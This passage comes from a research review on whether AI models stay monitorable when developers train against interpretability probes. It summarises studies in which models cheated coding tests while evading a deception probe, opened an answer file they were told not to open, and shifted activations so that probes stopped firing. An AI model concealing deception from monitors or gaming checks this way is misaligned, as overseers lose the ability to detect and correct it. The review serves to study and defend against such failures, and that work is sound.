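| Written reasoning | 0.92 | | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, written reasoning helps show whether a model relied on a hint, because doing so often leaves a contradiction. For example, the steps might arrive at 80 while the final answer is 60. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. Adding the logit lens nearly made up for the missing text. On ECQA, the written reasoning was little help. A model can write plausible support for almost any option, so the figures were only 26% and 7%.

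SIM-CoT trains each latent state to reconstruct a reasoning step, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that its decoder will produce a useful transcript. The decoder scored about 0.83 on GSM8K, lower than the logit lens, and on ECQA it turned every latent state into the same uninformative pattern beginning with "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. The results on familiar data fit this conclusion. On the unfamiliar SIQA data, however, probe scores fell by only 0.05 or 0.06 for the direct and written models, but by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, whose probe ended near chance. Monitors in real use will have to handle unfamiliar inputs, so this is a serious point against latent reasoning, although the evidence comes from one small base model and one pair of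 datasets.

The target may also be too easy. Because the hint is always right, a model that has learned to follow hints relies on the hint exactly when it would have failed without it. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising hard questions. The direct-answer model scored 0.87 on GSM8K given only the question and a bare answer, which suggests this accounts for a good part of the result.

The fine-tuned readers and the probes also needed labelled examples of the behaviour. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-14B, asked to judge the written reasoning, reached about 0.88 on GSM8K without any. Losing this ability to monitor without labelled examples is probably the biggest drawback of removing the text, since overseers can read a chain of thought to look for problems that nobody has collected examples of. The study didn't train any model against its monitors, so it doesn't show whether the signal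 in the activations would remain after such training.

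## Training against a probe: the warning, the replies and the tests

Ferreira and colleagues monitored models that had not been trained to evade a probe. But developers have a reason to use probes in training, because a model can learn to give answers that look honest or harmless for the wrong reasons. If a probe detects the difference, training on its score might make the model honest instead of just making it look honest. In the simplest version, the developer adds the probe's score to the training loss. This differs from internal matching because there is no teacher to copy, but it raises the same question about monitoring.

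### The warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the warning in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued in item 27 that developers who optimise against a detector of unaligned thoughts get partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, hosts an edited copy of the list.

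Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, turned this into a rule in a March 2025 post called "The Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is that developers who use an interpretability technique to examine how a model produces its outputs should train only on the outputs. If they also train on the technique's results, Mowshowitz warns, they "will rapidly lose" their ability to know what is going on.

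The argument has four steps.

1. Overseers rely on a tool that reads the model's internals, because outputs can mislead them.
2. Training rewards whatever makes the tool report no problem.
3. A model can make the tool report no problem without behaving any better.
4. Training may therefore produce the good report without the good behaviour, and the report stops telling the overseers anything.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 requests and a probe flags 90 of them. Training then reduces the number of flags to zero. The model may have stopped giving harmful answers, or it may still give all 100. Before training, the absence of a flag was good evidence that an answer was harmless, but now it is consistent with either possibility.

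The first two steps are hard to dispute once a developer trains this way. The third is true at least in principle, since Braun and colleagues proved that the internals and function of simple networks can each change without the other. The argument is weakest in moving from the third step to the fourth. Even if a model could score well on the tool without behaving better, training may never find a way to do so, especially if behaving better is easy.

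"The tool" is also ambiguous. If training spoils only the probe that the developer used, fitting a new one solves the problem. Mowshowitz's rule depends on the stronger claim that training spoils similar tools too, or at least that developers can't count on those tools still working. Yudkowsky's wording is more careful, because "partially" doesn't specify how much of each kind of change the developer gets.

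### Replies to the warning

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study training on internals before ruling it out. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which reports the largest of the tests below, agrees. All training optimises some stand-in for what developers want. Human ratings of a model's answers are one such stand-in, and models learn to exploit them, but nobody concludes that developers should never train on behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours using more of these stand-ins, but accepts that this also partly trains for hidden misbehaviour.

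This reply doesn't fully answer the warning. Internals may be no worse than behaviour as a training target, but a developer who trains only on behaviour can still use the internals as an independent check, which training on both may remove. This objection assumes that current tools are good enough for that check, which is far from settled.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* questions the fourth step more directly. Its principle is to avoid working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. If the training data require a concept, deleting the direction that represents it will eventually fail, because the model will find another way to express it. By the same logic, training puts much less pressure on a model to fool a tool when the model can easily learn the good behaviour. Fooling the tool only has to be harder than changing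 the behaviour. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, though limited.

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the warning for language models trained in the straightforward way, but describes two conditions under which the warning would not hold. One is an interpretability tool thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. The other is a system in which the training signal can't directly alter what the tool reads.

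Byrnes's example of the second condition is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must be responding to something inside a learned model of the world. In Byrnes's simplified picture, beliefs and desires are separate. Prediction errors correct the beliefs, while rewards adjust the desires, which are roughly a score computed from the beliefs. The bad feeling therefore changes what the person wants without directly pushing them to believe that the friend is fine.

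A language model has no such division, so one training signal can change both. Commenters on the post suggested gradient routing, which restricts the weights that a given signal can update, but it isn't clear that a language model has separate weights for its desires. Byrnes also noted that even under the scheme, if a plan that escapes the detector arises by chance, the reward will still reinforce it, and therefore describes the approach as worth studying rather than safe.

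Even so, the idea suggests a useful distinction for language models. Training can send a probe's error signal straight into the activations the probe reads, or it can use the probe only to help choose among finished answers. The first method can make the probe's readings unreliable much more directly.

### Spending some tools and saving others

Another reply is to use one set of tools in training and keep a different set for testing. Goodfire points out that a training tool has to use little compute because it runs constantly, while a final check can be slow and thorough. Sparse autoencoders might work for training. Testing could use AI agents that investigate a model at length, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

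Goodfire also protects the training probe by having it score text from the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so changes in the trained model's own activations can't alter the score. According to Goodfire, this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe still worked on the trained model afterward.

But the held-out tools may miss the same cases as the tools used in training. Suppose two tools each miss 10% of bad cases, and training removes every case the first tool catches, leaving only those it misses. If the tools' errors are independent, the second tool still catches 90% of the remaining cases. If both tools miss the same cases, the second catches none of them, even though it caught 90% of all bad cases before training.

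Goodfire concedes that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different any two of them can be. It mainly places its hopes in more flexible tools, such as activation oracles, but calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical until someone has tested them extensively. There is also a risk in how developers use a held-out tool. If they keep adjusting the training until this final check finds nothing, they are slowly training against it as well.

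### Toxicity, with one probe or ten

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested both ensembles of probes and held-out probes. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to reply to toxic comments from an online forum. A separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or not, and the researchers fitted linear probes to predict those labels from the model's average activations over the reply.

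They then trained the model in two ways. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, to make the least toxic reply more likely and the most toxic one less likely. The probe only chose between finished replies. For comparison, they also trained the model with the text classifier choosing the replies.

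In the other version, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with the probe's estimate of toxicity as a penalty:

L = L_text + λ · p_probe(h)

Here h is the average activation at layer 20, and λ is 1. The probe stayed fixed, but its error signal passed into the model's activations. Such a penalty might help a developer train a model on unfiltered text without making it toxic.

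In the table, "held-out" probes were fitted to the original model but not used in the training, and "refitted" probes were newly fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies (%) | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11 | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
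| Toxic text, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, 1 probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, 10 probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model's replies were toxic 22% or 23% of the time. Preference training with probes therefore reduced toxicity, and the probes still worked afterwards. The penalty had very little effect. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the drop from 38% to 35% amounts to three replies and could easily be chance.

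Surprisingly, readings in the first row got worse even though the training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe favors keeping the features that the probe reads, because those features separate the preferred replies from the rejected ones. That may be right, but I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

In that row, the newly fitted probe scored 0.770 and the old probes scored 0.866, although a new probe should normally do at least as well as an old one. This suggests the results are noisy, and each comes from a single training run.

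Using ten probes instead of one helped in preference training but not with the penalty. Refitting recovered a high AUROC in every run that used a probe, so Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are mostly unnecessary when refitting is possible. The held-out probes don't show whether similar tools fail together, because no probe in these runs failed badly enough to test this.

"Still monitorable" here means that a linear probe can distinguish the trained model's toxic replies from its other replies, as labeled by a text classifier. Wehner and Fritz note that they can't tell whether the model stopped producing toxic thoughts or still produced them but wrote politer replies. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, so finding it doesn't require a probe.

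### Honesty or concealment on coding tasks

Dishonesty is a harder case because the text may give no sign of it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks where cheating on the tests arises naturally. A model could earn the reward honestly or by cheating, and the researchers penalized it whenever a deception probe fired. Earlier studies of concealment had rewarded models directly for harmful output, which left them no harmless way to earn the reward.

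Some models stayed honest, while others deceived and evaded the probe. The result depended on the size of the probe penalty and the strength of a second penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. The February abstract of *The Obfuscation Atlas* says that training can produce honest models when both penalties are high enough, while the abstract of the ICML conference version says that it does so reliably.

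This is evidence against an absolute ban on training against probes, but it also confirms that concealment can arise in a fairly realistic setting. A developer who sets the penalties too low could end up with a deceptive model that the probe doesn't flag. Finding the right settings requires a way to recognise deception without relying on the probe, which is easier for cheating on a coding test than for most of the deception that worries safety researchers.

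Taufeeque and colleagues also found that probes can stop detecting deception during reinforcement learning without a probe penalty. Leaving a probe out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. They count a model as monitorable if the detector fires when the model deceives, which is a stricter standard than whether a new probe could learn to separate deceptive from honest text.

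### Fixed probes and updated ones

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested whether keeping the probe up to date helps. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

At each step, the model writes answers to a small batch of prompts, and one or more probes score every token. A score z above 0 means that the probe detects the unwanted property. The loss is

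L = (1/N) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · L_KL

where N is the number of tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and k runs over the probes. A token scoring 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, one scoring −0.4 adds 0.6, and anything at −1 or below adds nothing. The second term penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on ordinary, harmless exchanges. Nothing in the loss specifies what a good answer would be.

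The researchers tried several combinations of probes, including a single linear probe and a group of 16 nonlinear ones. They either kept the probes fixed or updated them after every change to the model. To update the probes, they ran the same labelled answers through the changed model and trained the probes further on the new activations.

With fixed probes, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer actually helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz had predicted this outcome, at least for the probe used in training. The activations had shifted past the probe's fixed threshold, while harmful and harmless answers remained as separable as before.

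Updating the probes substantially lowered harmfulness. The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so the models remained generally capable. The improvement also withstood a standard method for removing refusals, which raised the ordinary Llama 3 model's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07.

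These models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, so they mostly avoided harm in other ways. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. One answer to a request for fake product reviews counted upwards. A low harmfulness score can therefore come from a model that breaks down on certain topics, which is safer than helping but does not show good judgment.

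The honesty results are better in this respect. The MASK test first establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen model cited whistleblowers and suppressed records that it had made up. A model trained with updated probes said the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

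| Training against updated probes | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

The test used only 100 prompts, and the researchers picked the most honest checkpoint on the same benchmark, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. The gain from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the three methods is less certain.

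### What a refitted probe can still read

To test monitorability, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives the best AUROC at any layer.

| Model and property | Original model | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
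| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These figures are for updated probes. Linear probes could still detect the concept after training, although this became harder in some later layers when the researchers replaced the probe with a completely new one at every step. One might have expected updated probes to do the most damage, because each update counters the model's latest way of evading the probe, so training could in principle continue until no linear probe could detect the concept. Training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Fel and colleagues trained one model for 400 updates and also found that new probes recovered most of what the original probe had lost.

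These experiments therefore contradict the strong version of the warning, that training against one probe ruins all similar ones. But refitted probes did equally well (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) on the models trained against fixed probes, which still gave harmful answers. A developer therefore can't tell from a high refitted AUROC whether the training succeeded.

This follows from the definition of monitorable. The new probes learned from labelled answers in existing datasets, which the trained model read but did not write. They show that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, as any model that understands what it reads probably must, but not that a probe would catch the model planning something harmful itself. When the trained Llama model turned one request into a harmless dessert recipe, a refitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

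The honesty probes scored 0.99 on new examples from the dataset they had learned from, in which models lie because they are told to. But on MASK, where models lie under pressure, the same kind of probe scored 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Training the model lowered the score only slightly, but the probe was already weak at detecting the behaviour that the study set out to reduce.

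Refitting the probe also requires labels. A text classifier can label toxicity, and a person can check an answer against what a model said it believed. But a developer worried about deception that leaves no trace in the output would have no reliable examples to fit a new probe on. They would have to rely on the old probe, even though training against it while it was fixed had made its readings worthless.

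## How a concept moves out of a monitor's reach, and whether matching does the same

When a probe stops working after training, the concept it detected may have moved, disappeared from that layer, or taken a form that no linear probe can detect. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues published a way to tell these cases apart. Their employer, Goodfire, develops methods for training on model internals, so it has an interest in finding that models stay monitorable, though several of the study's results suggest otherwise.

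### Two kinds of rule and two gradients

Fel and colleagues distinguish expression rules, which limit how much of a concept appears in a model's text or activations, from reliance rules, which limit how much the concept affects the model's decision but let the model go on representing it. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model must rely on recognising the harm without expressing anything harmful.

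For a reliance rule, the training loss penalizes the output's sensitivity to the concept. If s is the model's score for an answer and v is the concept's direction in the activations, the simplest penalty is (∇s · v)². It is zero when a small change in the activations along v does not change the score.

For an expression rule, the loss is the probe's average score on text the model writes. In simplified form, its gradient is

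E[score × ∇ log π(text)] + E[∇ score]

where π(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text. The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the activations, so that the same text gets a lower score.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time, and a probe scores that answer 3 and the harmless alternative 0. The average score is 1.5. Training can lower the average to 0.3 either by making the harmful answer appear only 10% of the time, or by leaving it at 50% and lowering its score to 0.6. The loss is the same in both cases, but only the first change makes the model safer.

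A developer can remove the second term by treating each score as a fixed number, in effect a reward. The probe may still become unreliable as training changes the activations it reads. Applying the probe to a frozen copy of the initial model avoids this problem.

### Drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding

The five levels of monitoring, from the original probe (L1) to a separate model (L5), can reveal what went wrong. For example, in a layer with two dimensions, harmful inputs might have a mean activation of (2, 1) and harmless inputs a mean of (0, 0), while the original probe reads the first coordinate. Training against that probe could change the harmful activations in any of the ways below. A "gap" is the difference between a probe's average scores for harmful and harmless inputs.

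| Outcome | Harmful activations | Gap, original probe (L1) | Gap, new linear probe (L2) | New nonlinear probe (L3) | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 | works | 0 |
| Drift | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | works | 4 |
| Erasure | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | fails | 5 |
| Nonlinear encoding | half at (2, 1), half at (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | works | 10 |

The last column shows the average squared error per harmful input that the same change would produce under a loss that matches the original activations without a projector.

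A new probe doesn't always match the original probe's performance before drift. If activations scatter around each mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, drift lowers the original probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.5, and the best new linear probe reaches only 0.76. In the nonlinear case, the harmful and harmless inputs have the same mean, so no linear probe can separate them, but a probe that measures distance from the origin can.

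Fel and colleagues observed all three outcomes in DINOv2 when they trained it to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training pictures, every landbird had a land background and every waterbird a water background, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. With ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. Reliance penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

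When the penalty kept using the direction that initially represented the background, the encoder began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty didn't cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept up with this drift, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

The penalty that caused the erasure multiplies the output's sensitivity to the background by how strongly the activation represents the background. This product is zero if the classifier ignores the background or if the encoder stops representing it. When the background's direction was regularly recomputed, the encoder stopped representing the background, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect it at that layer.

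The nonlinear case came from LEACE, an existing method for removing a concept by making the average activation the same whether or not the concept is present. Applying LEACE in the middle of the network lowered the original probe's AUROC to 0.44 and a new linear probe's to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. Someone who tested only linear probes at the treated layer would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

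### Why a removed concept comes back

The paper also explains this mathematically in a small linear network. An encoder computes Wx from an input x, an operation P deletes the direction that represents an unwanted feature u, and a linear readout w produces the answer. If u helps with the task, the encoder's weights for u then change at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) · E[δu]

where δ is the network's error on each input. W_u does not appear on the right-hand side, so the feature needs no surviving trace to regrow from, and it starts to return immediately. It returns along Pw, the direction that the readout already uses for other features. Deleting it again soon afterwards therefore also damages features the developer wants to keep.

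Fel and colleagues found that updating the deletion often did not stop a small nonlinear network from using the feature. When they updated it every 20 steps or less often, the feature came back and a linear probe explained 90% to 93% of its variance. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy right after a fresh deletion was still 0.80, above the maximum of 0.652 for any network without the feature.

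The network had learned to store something close to a product. Suppose u and a useful feature c are each +1 or −1, and a layer stores c and u × c. The average of u × c is 0 for either value of u, so a linear probe can't detect u. Multiplying u × c by c recovers u exactly, and a later nonlinear layer can approximate that multiplication. A linear readout can't, so u affects behaviour only if later layers can decode it.

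This gives some support to the worry that constantly updated probes do the most damage, since the updates prevented drift and led to nonlinear encoding instead. But the evidence comes from one run of a toy network in which the deletion was exact and the task strongly rewarded the feature, and the language models behaved differently.

### Language models trained against a probe

In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues used the same Mistral and Llama models as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which uses a loss that sends gradients through the probe's score. They compared that loss with a reward based on the difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers, measured in a frozen copy of the initial model.

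| Model | Training | Harmfulness (0–1) | Safe but alarming prompts answered (%) | AUROC, original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Gradient through probe | 0.16 | 98 | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80 | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.71 | 98 | 0.87 |
| Llama | Gradient through probe | 0.19 | 90 | 0.52 |
| Llama | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86 | 0.85 |

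The reward reduced harmfulness much further and left the original probe nearly intact, but the models refused more harmless requests.

The two methods differ in several ways, so the table alone doesn't show why the original probe kept working under one and not the other. Two further comparisons suggest that the gradient through the probe is the reason. When the researchers used the same kind of probe as a reward, with no gradient through its score, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added the gradient through the probe to a loss that otherwise acted only through the model's output probabilities, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

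Longer training made the original probe worse. After 400 updates on Mistral with the gradient on, its AUROC at layer 19 was 0.30, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across layers, and nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. By the definitions above, this is drift, with little sign of nonlinear encoding.

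The loss was applied only at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers. If a developer had kept old probes at several layers as a backup, many would probably have become inaccurate together.

How far a concept's direction turns is a poor guide to whether a probe will still detect the concept. On Mistral, the frozen-copy reward turned the harmfulness direction by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. For example, suppose the harmful mean moves from (2, 0) to (2, 2.4) while the harmless mean stays at (0, 0). The direction between them turns by 50 degrees, but the gap between them remains 2 for a probe that uses only the first coordinate. Tsatsos reached a similar conclusion for output distillation, where the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned about as far as 38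 control directions unrelated to safety.

A frozen copy doesn't stop a model from exploiting the reward through its text. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, answers to harmful requests had become long moralizing monologues or strings of refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama 58%. The harmfulness score was still 0.01 and the original probes still worked, so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

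The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, but a second experiment with three runs per method supports the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-9B learned to solve number puzzles by reinforcement learning, with the answer in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version that penalized a score read from the activations nearly eliminated this behavior. The original probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two classes, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the gradient passed through the score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 when it did not. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

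In both experiments, the researchers tested the probes on text the trained model hadn't written. They used answers from an existing dataset for harmfulness and transcripts from the original model for the puzzles. As with the refitted probes in the previous section, the results therefore don't show that a probe would catch the trained model misbehaving in a new way.

### Probes wear out without any penalty

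Routine model updates would cause some of this loss anyway. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) froze probes for four safety-related concepts and tested them after such updates to two language models. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA) cut AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, did so in 2%. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of tests on probes that detect personal information, but in 8% of tests on probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them.

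New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so this too was mainly drift. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 cases that needed it without labels, by realigning the updated model's activations with the original's. That would be useful after training against a probe for deception, when a developer may have no labelled examples for a new probe. But the updates in the study were not designed to change what the probe read, so the method might not work in that setting.

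*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline on Qwen2.5-3B, where ordinary probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points (0.08 to 0.10) after fine-tuning for refusal. Probes that represent each activation by its angles to a shared set of reference points lost fewer than 5.

These figures are the right baseline for judging a matching loss. If a student's original probes lose a few points after training with that loss, the drop is no larger than in many models after routine fine-tuning.

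### How matching differs from a probe penalty

A penalty from one linear probe constrains a single direction in a layer that may have 4,096 dimensions, so the activations can move freely in every other direction. Squared-error matching without a projector penalizes movement in all directions. In the two-dimensional example, drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding all satisfy the probe penalty, but they raise the matching loss by 4, 5 and 10 respectively. A projector weakens this protection because a linear map can send (0, 1) back to (2, 1), so drift adds almost nothing to the loss. No linear map can undo the other two changes.

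Matching also gives a guarantee about the teacher's own probe. If the probe has weights w, and the teacher's and student's activations for an input are x and y, then

|w · x − w · y| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x − y‖

If the probe's weights have length 1 and two activations are 0.5 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.5. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. An error of 0.05 in each of 4,096 dimensions adds up to a distance of 3.2, which could erase a gap of 2 in the probe's score if the combined error pointed along the probe's weights.

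A gradient through a probe's score pushes activations in exactly the direction the probe reads. The errors left by a matching loss probably wouldn't line up with that direction, because the loss doesn't depend on the probe. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of loss.

This has two exceptions. A student narrower than its teacher may drop a rare but important concept that has low variance, even though nothing in the loss rewards hiding it. And if the teacher was itself trained against a probe, matching would copy activations on which that probe already fails.

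*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) compared the two kinds of target directly. The paper studied a diagnostic for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The diagnostic measures how much the last token's attention changes when the examples' labels are shuffled. Llama-2-7B began at 0.516, out of a maximum of √2 (about 1.414).

Training the model to maximise the diagnostic raised its value to 1.413, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Before training, the strongest attention weight fell on an example's label 58% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 26% of the time and otherwise fell mostly on formatting and other words. Training the model instead to match its original attention maps kept the diagnostic near 0.5 and MMLU accuracy near its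 starting level.

The maximised diagnostic clearly stopped being a sign of a healthy model. The case for matching is weaker, because fine-tuning with no extra loss also left the diagnostic at 0.50, so there was little damage for matching to prevent. Keeping the weights or the output probabilities close to the original worked too. The diagnostic may still have had some connection with in-context learning. In a simpler test with arbitrary labels, swapping the labels changed accuracy by 35 percentage points in the model with the maximised diagnostic and by 19 in the ordinary fine-tuned one.

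### Probes after a matching loss

The closest direct measurement comes from image models, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on one dataset, then trained new linear probes on its features for several other datasets. Their method adds the squared distance between the encoder's features and the original CLIP's features to the fine-tuning loss. The table shows the average change in probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points.

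| Fine-tuned on | No matching | Weights kept close | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Textures (DTD) | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |

Matching prevented nearly all of the damage and only slightly reduced accuracy on the new task, house numbers, from 97.5% to 96.95%. Mukhoti and colleagues matched features only on the fine-tuning images, but the features also stayed close to the originals on several other datasets. That is encouraging for monitoring, since a developer can't match activations on every input the monitor will be used on.

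These are L2 results because the probes were new. The model was also matched to its own earlier state, which is much easier than training a model from random weights to match a separate teacher.

FARE, the method for making CLIP robust to attack, is closer to an L1 test. Each of CLIP's fixed text vectors works like a linear probe that is never refitted. The text vectors still worked after FARE's training, but their average accuracy fell by 12 points. FARE also has to match features on attacked images, so this drop is probably larger than ordinary matching would cause.

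### What a trained-in similarity score leaves open

A match at one layer is weak evidence of a match at the others. In the bird experiment, a linear probe could not read the background at one layer but could read it again two layers later. Similarly, a student could match its teacher at layer 10 and then lose a concept by layer 20, where the monitor reads. Mukhoti and colleagues found that matching only the last layer did not prevent forgetting, so they matched several.

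Matching activations at every layer can still leave some token positions unconstrained. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model so that its activations on a manipulative version of a prompt match those on the plain version. Matching every token position caused problems in early experiments, so the final method matches only the longest ending that the two prompts share.

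*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to matching feed-forward activations and attention maps at every layer. The internal methods generally reduced sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. But Gemma-3-27B tends to write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers, and all three internal methods made this worse, while training on outputs nearly eliminated it. The main results concern behaviour, not probes, but they show that a successful match on some inputs and tokens doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every setting.

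A similarity score becomes weaker evidence once it has been used as the training loss. When two models are trained independently, a high score suggests that they are alike in other ways too, because neither was trained to raise it. After matching, the score is high because the loss rewarded it. In circuit distillation, for example, training raised CKA between the paired heads but not with the teacher's other heads.

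Cloos and colleagues found that linear regression, which has the same form as a projector loss, shares the weakness they had shown in CKA. On one dataset, details of the experiment were harder to decode from data with a nearly perfect regression score than from the real recordings. A developer should therefore check a matched student with a measure that the training didn't use, on layers and inputs that the training didn't match.

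If the purpose is to reuse probes, the best check is to test the probes themselves. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tried moving probes between language models using only unlabelled text. Better alignment between two models' representations did not mean better probe transfer. The probes that transferred best were simple ones based on the difference between class means.

A limited search found no study that trained a language model to match a separate teacher's hidden states and then tested the teacher's probes, new linear probes and nonlinear probes on it, so predictions about such a student are inferences. New linear probes would probably work well for common concepts, at least at the matched layers. The teacher's own probes should also work, after conversion through the projector if the loss used one. The main risk is probably that the student never learned to represent a rare concept.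 A concept hidden in a nonlinear code is probably a smaller risk, because matching doesn't reward the student for building one.
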